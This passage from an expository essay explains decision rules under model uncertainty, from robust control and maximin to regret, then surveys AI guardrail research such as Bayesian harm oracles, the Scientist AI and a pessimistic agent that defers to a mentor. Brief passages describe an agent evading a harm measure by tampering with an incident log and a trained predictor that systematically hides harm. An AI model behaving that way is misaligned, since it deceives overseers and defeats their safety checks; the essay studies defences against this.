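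The cart from the earlier example doubles its distance from its lane at every step unless it steers, and it gets a random bump with a variance of 1 at each step. In the nominal model, one unit of steering moves the cart by one unit, but the engineer thinks the true effect b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2. If the cart steers back by k times its distance, its next distance is 2 − bk times the current one, plus the bump. Trusting the nominal model gives k = 2. To make the worst case as good as possible, the engineer chooses k so that this multiplier has the same size at both ends of the range. That means 2 − 0.5k = 1.2k − 2, which gives k = 2.35. The table shows the average squared distance from the lane.

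| Steering response | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the distance | grows without limit | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 2.35 times the distance | 3.11 | 1.14 | 3.11 |

The robust cart does 14% worse if the estimate is exactly right, but it stays under control across the whole range. It also steers harder than the cart that acts on the estimate alone.

### A margin that optimal controllers lack

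Engineers turned to worst-case design partly because of a discovery about controllers that were optimal for their models. A controller's gain margin is how far the real effect of its actions can differ from the modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and a fully visible state, the optimal controller has a large guaranteed gain margin, and the system stays stable even if the controller's actions have little more than half the effect the model predicts.

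Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so they estimate it with a Kalman filter. Engineers call the combination of controller and filter linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It was unclear whether LQG control had any guaranteed margin until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

Doyle's example has two quantities that grow if left alone, one control signal, and a noisy sensor that measures only the first quantity. The optimal controller fails if the real effect of its actions exceeds the modelled effect by more than a fraction 1/(df), where

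f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances relative to the sensor noise. When both are close to zero, the product df is 16, so the system tolerates an excess of about 6%. When both are 60, it tolerates 1%, and larger values bring the tolerance arbitrarily close to zero. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often increased q and σ in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive to errors. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of the example in which the controller fails if its actions are 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than the model predicts.

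The filter is the weak point because it uses the model to predict the effect of the controller's commands. If the commands have a stronger effect than the model predicts, the filter's estimate is wrong in a way that depends on those commands, and the controller then reacts to the wrong estimate. The separation principle does not rule this out, because it assumes that the model is right.

Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each LQG controller, though he did not show that every one is fragile. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model, an idea that engineers developed into a method called loop transfer recovery. Suitably chosen noise makes the filter rely less on its model and more on its measurements, so a deliberately wrong model can produce a safer controller.

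The problem still affects current equipment. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) tested LQG controllers for an alignment system at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so a small extra delay could destabilise the system. The paper therefore kept the LQG objective, which optimises average performance, but added an H-infinity bound, a worst-case limit on how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance at any frequency.

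### Robust does not mean timid

In Brainard's problem, the loss is (1 − bu)². If the agent knows only that the effect b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the loss is always largest at one end of that range, so the agent needs to check only the two ends.

| Action u | Cost if b = 0.5 | Cost if b = 1.5 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
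| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Choosing for the worst case gives u = 1, the same as acting on the point estimate. The milder action of 0.8, which is best on average when the two ends are equally likely, has a worst-case cost of 0.36. It overshoots less if b is large but falls further short of the target if b is small. An agent that averages over the two cases still prefers 0.8, because it lowers the cost in the first case more than it raises it in the second. An agent that considers only the worst case prefers u = 1, because 0.8 makes the cost higher when b is small.

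For any range of positive effects, the worst-case action is the one that suits the midpoint. If the range is 0.01 to 1.99, the agent chooses u = 1, although its worst cost of 0.98 is barely lower than the cost of doing nothing. If the range is −0.01 to 2.01, any action might make things worse, so the agent does nothing. Whether worst-case choice is bold or passive can therefore depend on a small change to the hypotheses at the edge of the set. With the same change, an agent that gives the two ends equal probability would reduce its action only from 0.505 to 0.495.

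### The dispute over robust monetary policy

According to *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), Peter von zur Muehlen applied robust control to monetary policy in a 1982 working paper that no journal published. Two decades later, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent made it a recognised method in macroeconomics. They describe policy as a game in which the policymaker moves first and an imaginary "evil agent" then distorts the model to do as much harm as possible.

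A limit on the distortion keeps the game from being hopeless. Watson and Holmes describe it as a ball around the reference model, containing every probability distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. This measures how quickly data would reveal the difference between two distributions. If the reference probability of an event is p and the distorted probability is q, the divergence is

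q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the cart has no brake test and puts the probability of ice at 1%, which is below the 1.9% at which driving slowly becomes better. The divergence between 1.9% and 1% is only 0.0034, so a cart that guards against distortions of this size or a little more drives slowly. If the true rate were 1.9%, the cart would typically need records from nearly 900 mornings before they favoured that rate over 1% by twenty to one, so a cart with fewer records has good reason to guard against the higher rate. The rule is ordinary expected value when the radius is zero, and it becomes Wald's maximin when the radius reaches 4.6, because the ball then includes certain ice.

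Hansen and Sargent similarly chose the size of the ball to include models that the available data can't easily distinguish from the reference model. The distortions let the shocks depend on the model's past in arbitrary ways, so they can represent missing variables and wrong dynamics as well as wrong coefficients.

Andrew Levin and John Williams (2003), whom Vansteenberghe quotes, argued that the robustness of such rules "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers' uncertainty extends well beyond the neighbourhood of one model. One limit is that the divergence is infinite for any model that gives some probability to an event with zero probability under the reference model. If the cart's reference model includes only dry and icy floors, no radius will add an oil spill.

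Levin and Williams instead compared three models that differed in how people form expectations and how long economic disturbances last. Simple rules that moved interest rates fairly gradually worked well in all three as long as the central bank cared about both inflation and output, but no simple rule did if it cared only about inflation.

A list of models can also be too narrow. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) found that rules that set the change in the interest rate, rather than its level, performed almost as well as possible in four models. Christiano and Gust then examined interest-rate rules in a model with a different kind of friction. Over much of the range examined, these rules led to explosive paths or left the outcome undetermined. The risk of either was lowest for a rule that responded strongly to inflation, weakly to output, and gradually overall.

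The worst case across several rival models can also depend on a single unusual model. Taylor and Williams (2010) warned that rules chosen for the worst case "can be very sensitive to outlier models". They describe a less extreme compromise, a modest response to the output gap, which was not optimal in any model but did not perform very badly in any of them.

Hansen and Sargent's approach often recommends stronger responses to economic disturbances than ordinary optimal policy does, the opposite of Brainard's caution. Onatski and Williams (2003) suggested that this probably reflects how researchers describe the uncertainty, since some formulations give too much weight to doubts about slow movements in the economy. The finding that robust policy is aggressive therefore depends on which set of possibilities researchers choose to consider.

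Doubt can also change how much an agent experiments. Vansteenberghe reviews a 2008 study by Cogley and co-authors in which a central bank is unsure which of several models is right. The bank has more reason to experiment if it distrusts only the models, but it experiments little or not at all if it also distrusts the probabilities it assigns to them.

### When nature can choose again at every step

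An agent that acts over many steps has to consider the worst case for whole sequences of actions. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for doing this with a robust Markov decision process. Where an ordinary process has a single probability distribution over next states, the robust version has a set of them, written P(s, a) for action a in state s. The agent finds the value V of each state from the worst-case Bellman equation:

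V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the agent finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected future value. It then picks the action with the highest total. If the task has a fixed end, the agent can start there and work backwards, as in ordinary planning.

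This works because of an assumption called rectangularity, which means that nature, the imaginary opponent, can choose the worst distribution for each state and action independently. The agent can then solve many small problems instead of one large one. Without rectangularity or some similar structure, finding the best worst-case policy is computationally intractable in general.

The assumption fits badly when the uncertainty is about a fixed context, because one context determines all the distributions at once. Suppose a pipe has leaked onto one of the two sections of a cart's route, but the cart doesn't know which. A wet section delays it by 10 seconds, and a detour around both sections delays it by 12. The direct route delays it by 10 seconds under either hypothesis, so the cart should take that route even if it considers only the worst case. But an agent that finds the worst case separately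 for each section treats both as wet, calculates a worst-case delay of 20 seconds, and takes the detour. With ten sections and a single leak, it would calculate a delay of 100 seconds instead of 10.

Bielecki, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty*, distinguish these two problems. In robust control, one worst-case hypothesis holds for the whole run. In what they call strong robust control, the worst-case hypothesis can change every period, depending on everything that has happened so far. Strong robust control is always at least as pessimistic as robust control. The two give the same answer when the same hypothesis is worst in every state, as in an investment problem where a low return always hurts. Strong robust control may be more accurate if the context can change at any step, as on a floor that may freeze during the crossing.

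An agent that expects nature to choose again also has nothing to learn from a test. In the icy floor example, even if a brake test found good grip, nature could still make the floor icy before the cart sped up.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent can consider several probability distributions instead of trusting one or using none. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed that it calculate the expected value of each action under every distribution it considers reasonable, then choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule is the same as maximizing ordinary expected value if the agent considers only one distribution, as Watson and Holmes note, and the same as Wald's maximin if it considers every possible distribution.

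The rule can explain the usual preference in the Ellsberg paradox. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The lowest expected value of a $100 bet on red from that urn is $30, and the same is true of a bet on blue. In the urn with 50 balls of each colour, either bet has an expected value of $50. So this person prefers the known urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain that preference, because red and blue can't both have a chance below one half in the unknown urn.

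In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argued that rational agents should not have such sets of probabilities. Suppose an agent's probability for a hypothesis H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent is about to be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
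|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range of probabilities, so an agent that judges each one separately by its lowest expected value refuses both and gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking them together. An agent with a single probability never refuses both, because A is worth taking if the probability is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

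Elga stipulates that the agent knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money, and doesn't change its opinion of H between the offers. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent in this position would not refuse both bets, since taking both guarantees a gain.
2. If rational agents can have sets of probabilities, there must be some rule for acting on them.
3. A rule that lets the agent refuse any bet with a negative expected value somewhere in the set lets it refuse both.
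4. A rule that forbids refusing B just because the agent has refused A makes the choice depend on a past decision that no longer affects any payoff.
5. A rule that picks one probability from the set avoids these problems, but the agent then acts as though it had a single probability.
6. So a rational agent should have a single probability for H.

The argument depends on steps 3 to 5 covering every reasonable rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule seems to be an exception if the agent plans ahead. Once the agent holds A, adding B raises its lowest expected value from −5 to a guaranteed 5, so it would accept B. If it refused A, it would refuse B too and end up with nothing, so it accepts A and then B. Its choice about B depends on what it did earlier, but only because holding A changes what B is worth. An agent that doesn't know B is coming would still refuse both, but Elga's first premise doesn't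 apply to that agent.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) replied more generally that Elga's assumptions about rational choice over time are too strong, and that an agent with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Susanna Rinard (2015) denied that a rule has to classify every action as permissible or not. In her view, if refusing a bet is better under only some probabilities in the set, it is indeterminate whether refusing is rational. Refusing both bets is definitely irrational, because it is the wrong choice under every probability in the set. This answers Elga's charge, but it gives the agent less guidance when it faces only one bet.

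The argument is a stronger objection to judging choices one at a time than to having a set of probabilities. The agent that refuses both bets makes the same mistake as the cart that takes the detour. The two bets can't both lose, whether H is true or false, just as the leak can't be in both places. An agent that chooses for the worst case therefore has to consider the worst case for its whole plan.

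### What the guarantee costs

Protecting against the worst case may sacrifice a lot in the other cases, even when the agent correctly identifies the worst case. Chen and Myung (2020), in *Nonparametric Adaptive Bayesian Stochastic Control Under Model Uncertainty*, object that worst-case methods usually treat every hypothesis in the set equally, even if some are much less plausible than others. They and Bielecki and colleagues quote Lim, Shanthikumar and Shen's warning that a robust solution can be very bad if the true model is close to the best one in the set.

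In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) study a policymaker with noisy estimates of what its instruments do. They prove that when the policymaker has more than one target, the only rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss is to ignore the data and keep the status quo.

Suppose, for example, that a central bank wants to lower inflation by one point and leave unemployment unchanged, and its loss is the sum of the squared misses. If it does nothing, the loss is always 1. If its instrument affects unemployment but not inflation, any action only pushes unemployment off target, so the loss exceeds 1. Because the data are noisy, a rule that ever acts will sometimes act in this case, so its worst expected loss is higher than that of doing nothing.

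Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend neither doing nothing nor using the plug-in rule, which treats the estimates as exact. Suppose there is one target and the desired result is 1. If the estimated effect is 0.01, the plug-in rule gives an action of 100. If the true effect is 0.5, that action produces a result of 50. Estimates this close to zero may be rare, but the loss grows so quickly as they approach zero that the expected loss is infinite.

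They recommend a dampened version of the plug-in rule. With one instrument and one target, an estimate x and a sampling variance s², it sets the action to x/(x² + s²), which is Brainard's formula with the estimate in place of the mean. This greatly reduces the action when the estimate is small relative to s, but barely changes it when the estimate is large. If s is 0.3, for example, an estimate of 0.01 leads to an action of 0.11 instead of 100, and an estimate of 1 leads to 0.92 instead of 1.

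With one instrument and at least two targets, the worst expected loss of the dampened rule is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing. Montiel Olea and colleagues obtain this figure partly by numerical calculation, and the bound they prove entirely by analysis is 16.9%. The policymaker accepts this small extra loss in the worst case but can gain a great deal when the estimates are good. When Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the rule to monetary policy, it dampened the plug-in action noticeably, but the resulting action was often still decisive.

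The limit on the loss depends on how biased the estimates are, but not on how noisy they are. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer a noisy estimate that is right on average to a precise one that is systematically wrong. An ordinary measure of accuracy, such as mean squared error, may favour the precise but biased estimate.

Another compromise is to distrust the model by a stated amount. Watson and Holmes describe a set of distributions that each give a weight of 1 − ε to the agent's own model and ε to some alternative. If the alternative can be any distribution, the lowest expected value of an action is 1 − ε times its expected value under the agent's model plus ε times the value of its worst result. Under this rule, a cart that puts the chance of ice at 1% should drive slowly if ε is above about 0.9%. The agent still has to choose ε, but it can state its distrust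 as a number that others can question.

### Minimising the largest regret

An agent can also judge actions by regret instead of by their worst result. Vansteenberghe cites Charles Manski, whose planner uses this rule when it can't assign probabilities to what it doesn't know. Using this rule, the cart on the icy floor ran the brake test, which it had rejected when choosing for the worst case.

Minimising the largest loss and minimising the largest regret can give different choices only when the lowest achievable loss differs between hypotheses. In Brainard's problem, an agent that knew b could always reach its target with zero loss, so regret equals loss and both rules give u = 1. Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that with several targets and several instruments, doing nothing is the only rule that minimises the largest regret, so minimising regret does not always prevent inaction.

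Regret also makes the choice between two actions depend on which other actions are available. Suppose a cart must choose a route without knowing whether an aisle is clear.

| Route | Aisle clear | Aisle blocked | Largest regret with A and B | Largest regret with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | not available | 8 |

With only A and B available, the cart takes A. If C becomes available, it switches to B, although nothing about A or B has changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this as an objection to the rule in 1954. A defender can reply that with C available, the cart could have earned more when the aisle is blocked, so A's result of 3 looks worse. But a designer who uses this rule has to choose carefully which actions to list, as well as which hypotheses. Expected value and worst-case choice don't have this problem because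 they score each action independently of the alternatives.

### Shrinking the set as data arrive

Much of the loss from worst-case choice comes from guarding against hypotheses that the data have already made implausible. Bielecki and colleagues propose adaptive robust control, in which the agent keeps choosing for the worst case but narrows the set as it learns. At each step, it updates an estimate c of the unknown quantity and forms a confidence region around it. Nature can choose only from that region. The agent solves

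W(t, x, c) = min over a of max over θ in the region of E[W(t + 1, x′, c′)],

where x is the ordinary state, W is the worst-case expected loss, and x′ and c′ are the next state and estimate. Because the estimate is part of the state, the agent takes into account that later data will change the region. An agent that plans by anticipated utility does not.

Bielecki and colleagues tested the method on an investor who divides money between a bank account and a risky asset. The investor doesn't know the asset's mean return in excess of the bank's interest, only that it lies between −1 and 1. The true value was 0.07. They simulated 1,000 paths for each method and compared three kinds of investor.

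The classical robust investor assumed the lowest possible return, −1, and never bought any of the asset, so it ended up with the least money. The investor that acted on its latest point estimate had the highest average wealth but also took the most risk. The adaptive robust investor was between the other two in both average wealth and risk. It had the best ratio of expected gains to expected losses at every horizon except the shortest. The results were similar when the investors also didn't know how variable the returns were.

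The difference comes from the confidence region. With a known standard deviation of 0.3 and a confidence level of 90%, the region after t observations is the estimate plus or minus about 0.49/√t. If the estimate stays at 0.07, the whole region lies above zero after about 50 observations. Holding at least a little of the risky asset is then better than holding none, even in the worst case.

The test disadvantaged the classical investor because a range from −1 to 1 is extremely wide. If the range had started at 0.02, even this investor would have had a reason to buy. The test also favored the adaptive robust investor, because the researchers used the true model to decide which estimates its plan should cover. They acknowledge that this would be impossible with real market data and suggest using an estimated model instead.

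The adaptive robust agent's guaranteed loss can't be higher than that of the strong robust agent, which faces the same opponent with the full set. Bielecki and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that it also can't be higher than that of the classical robust agent. Chen and Myung note that the method is hard to apply when there are many unknown quantities, and that researchers have turned to machine learning to approximate the solution.

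Shrinking the set also weakens the guarantee. A 90% region misses the true value about one time in ten, and the agent then has no protection against the values it has excluded. A higher confidence level makes these misses rarer but keeps the agent cautious for longer.

Finally, the investor could observe the asset's returns without owning any of it, an advantage that many agents lack. A cart that always drives slowly collects little evidence about how it would stop from full speed. It may therefore rule out few hypotheses and stay cautious indefinitely unless it runs a test.

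## Acting on every hypothesis the evidence leaves plausible

The investor who used adaptive robust control grew less cautious as the data narrowed the range of possible returns. An agent can do the same with whole theories, by keeping only those that the evidence leaves plausible and guarding against the worst of them.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a new fluid for the warehouse floor and three theories about it. Harm here means someone needs medical treatment.

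| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the robot uses the fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Irritant | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Toxic | 0.01 | 0.6 |

A robot that acts on the most probable theory puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. One that averages over the theories gets 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0078, or about 0.8%. A robot could also drop the implausible theories and use the highest estimate among the rest. If it keeps every theory with at least 5% of the top posterior, the toxic theory drops out and the estimate is 1%. Lowering the cut-off to 1% of the top posterior keeps the toxic theory and raises the estimate to 60%.

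Suppose the robot may use the fluid only if the chance of harm is below 2%. Given the same evidence, it uses the fluid with the 5% cut-off but not with the 1% cut-off. The decision therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and a designer needs a reason for choosing one.

The average is a serious alternative to both. It accounts for the toxic theory, which contributes 0.006 of the 0.0078, and it is the right figure for calculating expected value if the posterior is right. Guarding against the worst plausible theory makes more sense when the posterior itself is in doubt. If the toxic theory's probability should have been 5% instead of 1%, the average would be about 3% and the robot should have stopped. A robot with a 1% cut-off would have stopped in either case.

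### A cautious but plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's action if it may be too dangerous. Developers wouldn't have to write a rule defining harm, but they would need data with information about harm.

The paper's illustration is a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct expert is in the minority, but the highest risk estimate on the committee can't be lower than the true risk. Real theories don't all fit equally well, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each one is.

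One method multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product. For the cleaning fluid, the products are 0.0009 for the harmless theory, 0.0009 for the irritant theory and 0.006 for the toxic theory, so the method uses the toxic theory's 60%. It would no longer use that figure if the toxic theory's posterior fell below about 0.15%.

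The method can't understate the risk once the true theory has the highest posterior:

1. The chosen theory has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's.
2. Its posterior is no higher than the true theory's.
3. So its chance of harm must be at least as high as the true one.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable if the observations are independent draws from one source, the theories are distinct and countable, and the true one starts with a probability above zero. The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed. Once the true theory leads, a robot that used only the most probable theory would also be right, so the search is useful mainly before then. It can work earlier because the argument only requires the true theory to be at least as probable as the chosen one. For the cleaning fluid,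 the search gives a safe answer whichever of the three theories is true.

### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on what it does. The shop that always charged 8 could have collected sales figures forever without finding the true demand curve. In such cases the true theory may never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any small number δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior.

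The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent gives probability 0.5 each to the true theory and a rival theory that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The reciprocal starts at 1/0.5 = 2. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to 0.357, which makes the reciprocal 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.833, which makes it 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the reciprocal's average after the flip is still 2.

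In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If that price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to make money by buying the share and selling it after such a rise. The reciprocal rises twentyfold when the posterior falls to a twentieth of the theory's prior, so the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

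This result gives a reason to choose a particular cut-off. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step. As long as it is in the set, the highest chance of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true chance.

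Suppose each of the three theories about the fluid started with a prior of one third. A 95% guarantee then requires an α below 1.7%, and a 99% guarantee requires an α below 0.33%. The toxic theory has 1% of the combined posterior, so an α of 1.6% excludes it and an α of 0.3% includes it. An α of 5% would provide a guarantee of only about 85%. Like the guarantee on the icy floor, these guarantees limit how often the estimate is too low, not how much harm follows when it is.

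To set α, the designer has to know the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. With three theories, the designer can use the smallest of the three priors. An infinite list has no smallest prior, so the designer has to guess.

The cautious set is particularly useful when the evidence can't distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory says harm happens when someone gets hurt, and another says it happens when the incident log records an injury. As long as the log is accurate, both fit the data equally well. An agent that settled on the second theory could avoid "harm" by tampering with the log. If α is small enough, both theories probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

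### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined each lever's average reward, and the agent initially gave all 1,024 possible lists equal probability. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the run ended, so the levers with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion. A run also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocked every lever.

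Over 10,000 runs, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The product method was about as cautious as the guardrail with a very small α.

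This doesn't show that the cautious set beats averaging, but the test favoured averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list with the equal probabilities the agent assumed, so its posterior was exactly right. A test in which the agent's prior is wrong would reveal more about the value of caution.

A comparison guardrail that knew the true theory also allowed many explosions when the limit on the probability of harm was 10% per action. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the risk over a whole run below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

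The researchers also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.1%. At larger values, the estimate was still high enough much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this result came from the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

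### From a guardrail to the Scientist AI

The group has since built its research around a broader proposal, the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system should keep a posterior over competing theories, favouring those that are simple and fit the data, because settling on one explanation leads to overconfident predictions.

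In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out the argument for the system's predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "X is true" from "someone claimed X", so a false claim counts as evidence about the speaker instead of as a fact about the world. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent.

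The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's single probability, which approximates an average over theories. Suppose the risk of harm without the cleaning fluid is 0.1%. On the average estimate, which the 2026 guardrail would act on, using the fluid raises the odds of harm about eightfold. Under the toxic theory, which the 2024 guardrail would act on if its cut-off were low, using the fluid raises them about 1,500-fold. However, the 2026 paper recommends wider safety margins, and withholding answers, when the predictor's approximation may be poor.

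Its main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training could produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability of this is at most R × C. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured R or C, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because hiding a serious harm takes coordinated errors across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

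The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. Its safety criterion also depends on the posterior, so the cleaning robot would count as safe even if the posterior gave too little weight to the toxic theory and someone fell ill. The paper contains requirements, arguments and proofs but no trained system, and it leaves open how to label the training data automatically.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

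A guardrail can only block what another system proposes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the planning itself. Their idealised agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If β is 95%, the cleaning robot plans for the harmless and irritant theories, whose combined probability is 99%. If β is 99.5%, it also plans for the toxic one.

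Such an agent tends to avoid anything new, so it can hand its next choice to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. To decide, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates what the mentor would earn under them. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, suppose the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The agent defers if the margin is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. It always defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

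The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. Here w is the prior of the true model and c is a constant that depends on the event.

The proof relies on a pessimistic twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No data can count against the twin before E, so its posterior stays at c times the true model's. The true model's posterior probably never falls very far, by the same share-price argument as before. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models the agent plans for. Any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

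The required β can be very close to 100%. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better posterior. If this raised w to 50%, a β of 99.75% would be enough.

The designers don't have to describe the disaster in advance or even be able to recognise it, because for every sufficiently simple event that has never happened, some hypothesis fits the evidence so far and predicts the worst if the event occurs. This is also true of harmless and beneficial events, so the agent avoids the first use of a good medicine just as it avoids the first use of a poison, and someone else has to use the medicine first.

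The agent can still do more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it improves on the mentor by changing how often it takes actions the mentor also takes.

The theorem assumes that the agent's list contains the true world and every model a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. It also assumes that a computer can recognise the event within slightly tighter limits. To show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, Cohen and Hutter further assume that the list of mentor models contains the mentor's real policy and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount.

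They also prove that the chance of deferring falls to zero over time, but not how quickly. If it fell as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent would defer about 14 times in a million steps. If it fell as 1/√t, it would defer about 2,000 times. The mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and the theorem doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. But the mentor only has to choose safe actions, which is less demanding than having to recognise every dangerous plan in order to veto it.

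### When the true theory is not on the list

All of these guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, for instance that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds between them by 1.5 one way or the other. After 150 tosses, a lead of 12 heads or 12 tails is ordinary, and it makes one theory 130 times as probable as the other. The lead will later reverse, and the agent will become just as confident of the opposite. A 5% cut-off doesn't help, because the trailing theory falls below it each time.

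In other cases the posterior concentrates on the theory closest to the truth overall, but that theory may be wrong about harm. Suppose the theory that a delivery route is safe makes each ordinary observation 1% more likely than a rival theory does, because it describes the traffic better. After 1,000 observations, it is about 21,000 times as probable as the rival, even though the rival may be right about the one junction where people get hurt. An approximately true theory can protect the agent only if it keeps enough posterior probability and doesn't understate the danger, and the proofs guarantee neither.

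One reply is to consider enough hypotheses to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider every world that a computer could simulate. Bengio and colleagues allow theories written in ordinary language, mathematics and code of any length, which they say could express every known scientific model.

But a longer list requires a lower cut-off. Under a common prior, a theory's probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is less than one in 10^300, and the cut-off α has to be smaller still. The set then also contains any shorter theory that predicts disaster and fits the data equally well. The guarantee is valid, but the guardrail may block almost every action.

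In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) doubt that any practical list of hypotheses could be long enough. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as an attempt to do without complete models (Filan, 2021, interview with Kosoy). The theory builds on the sets of probabilities that Elga objected to.

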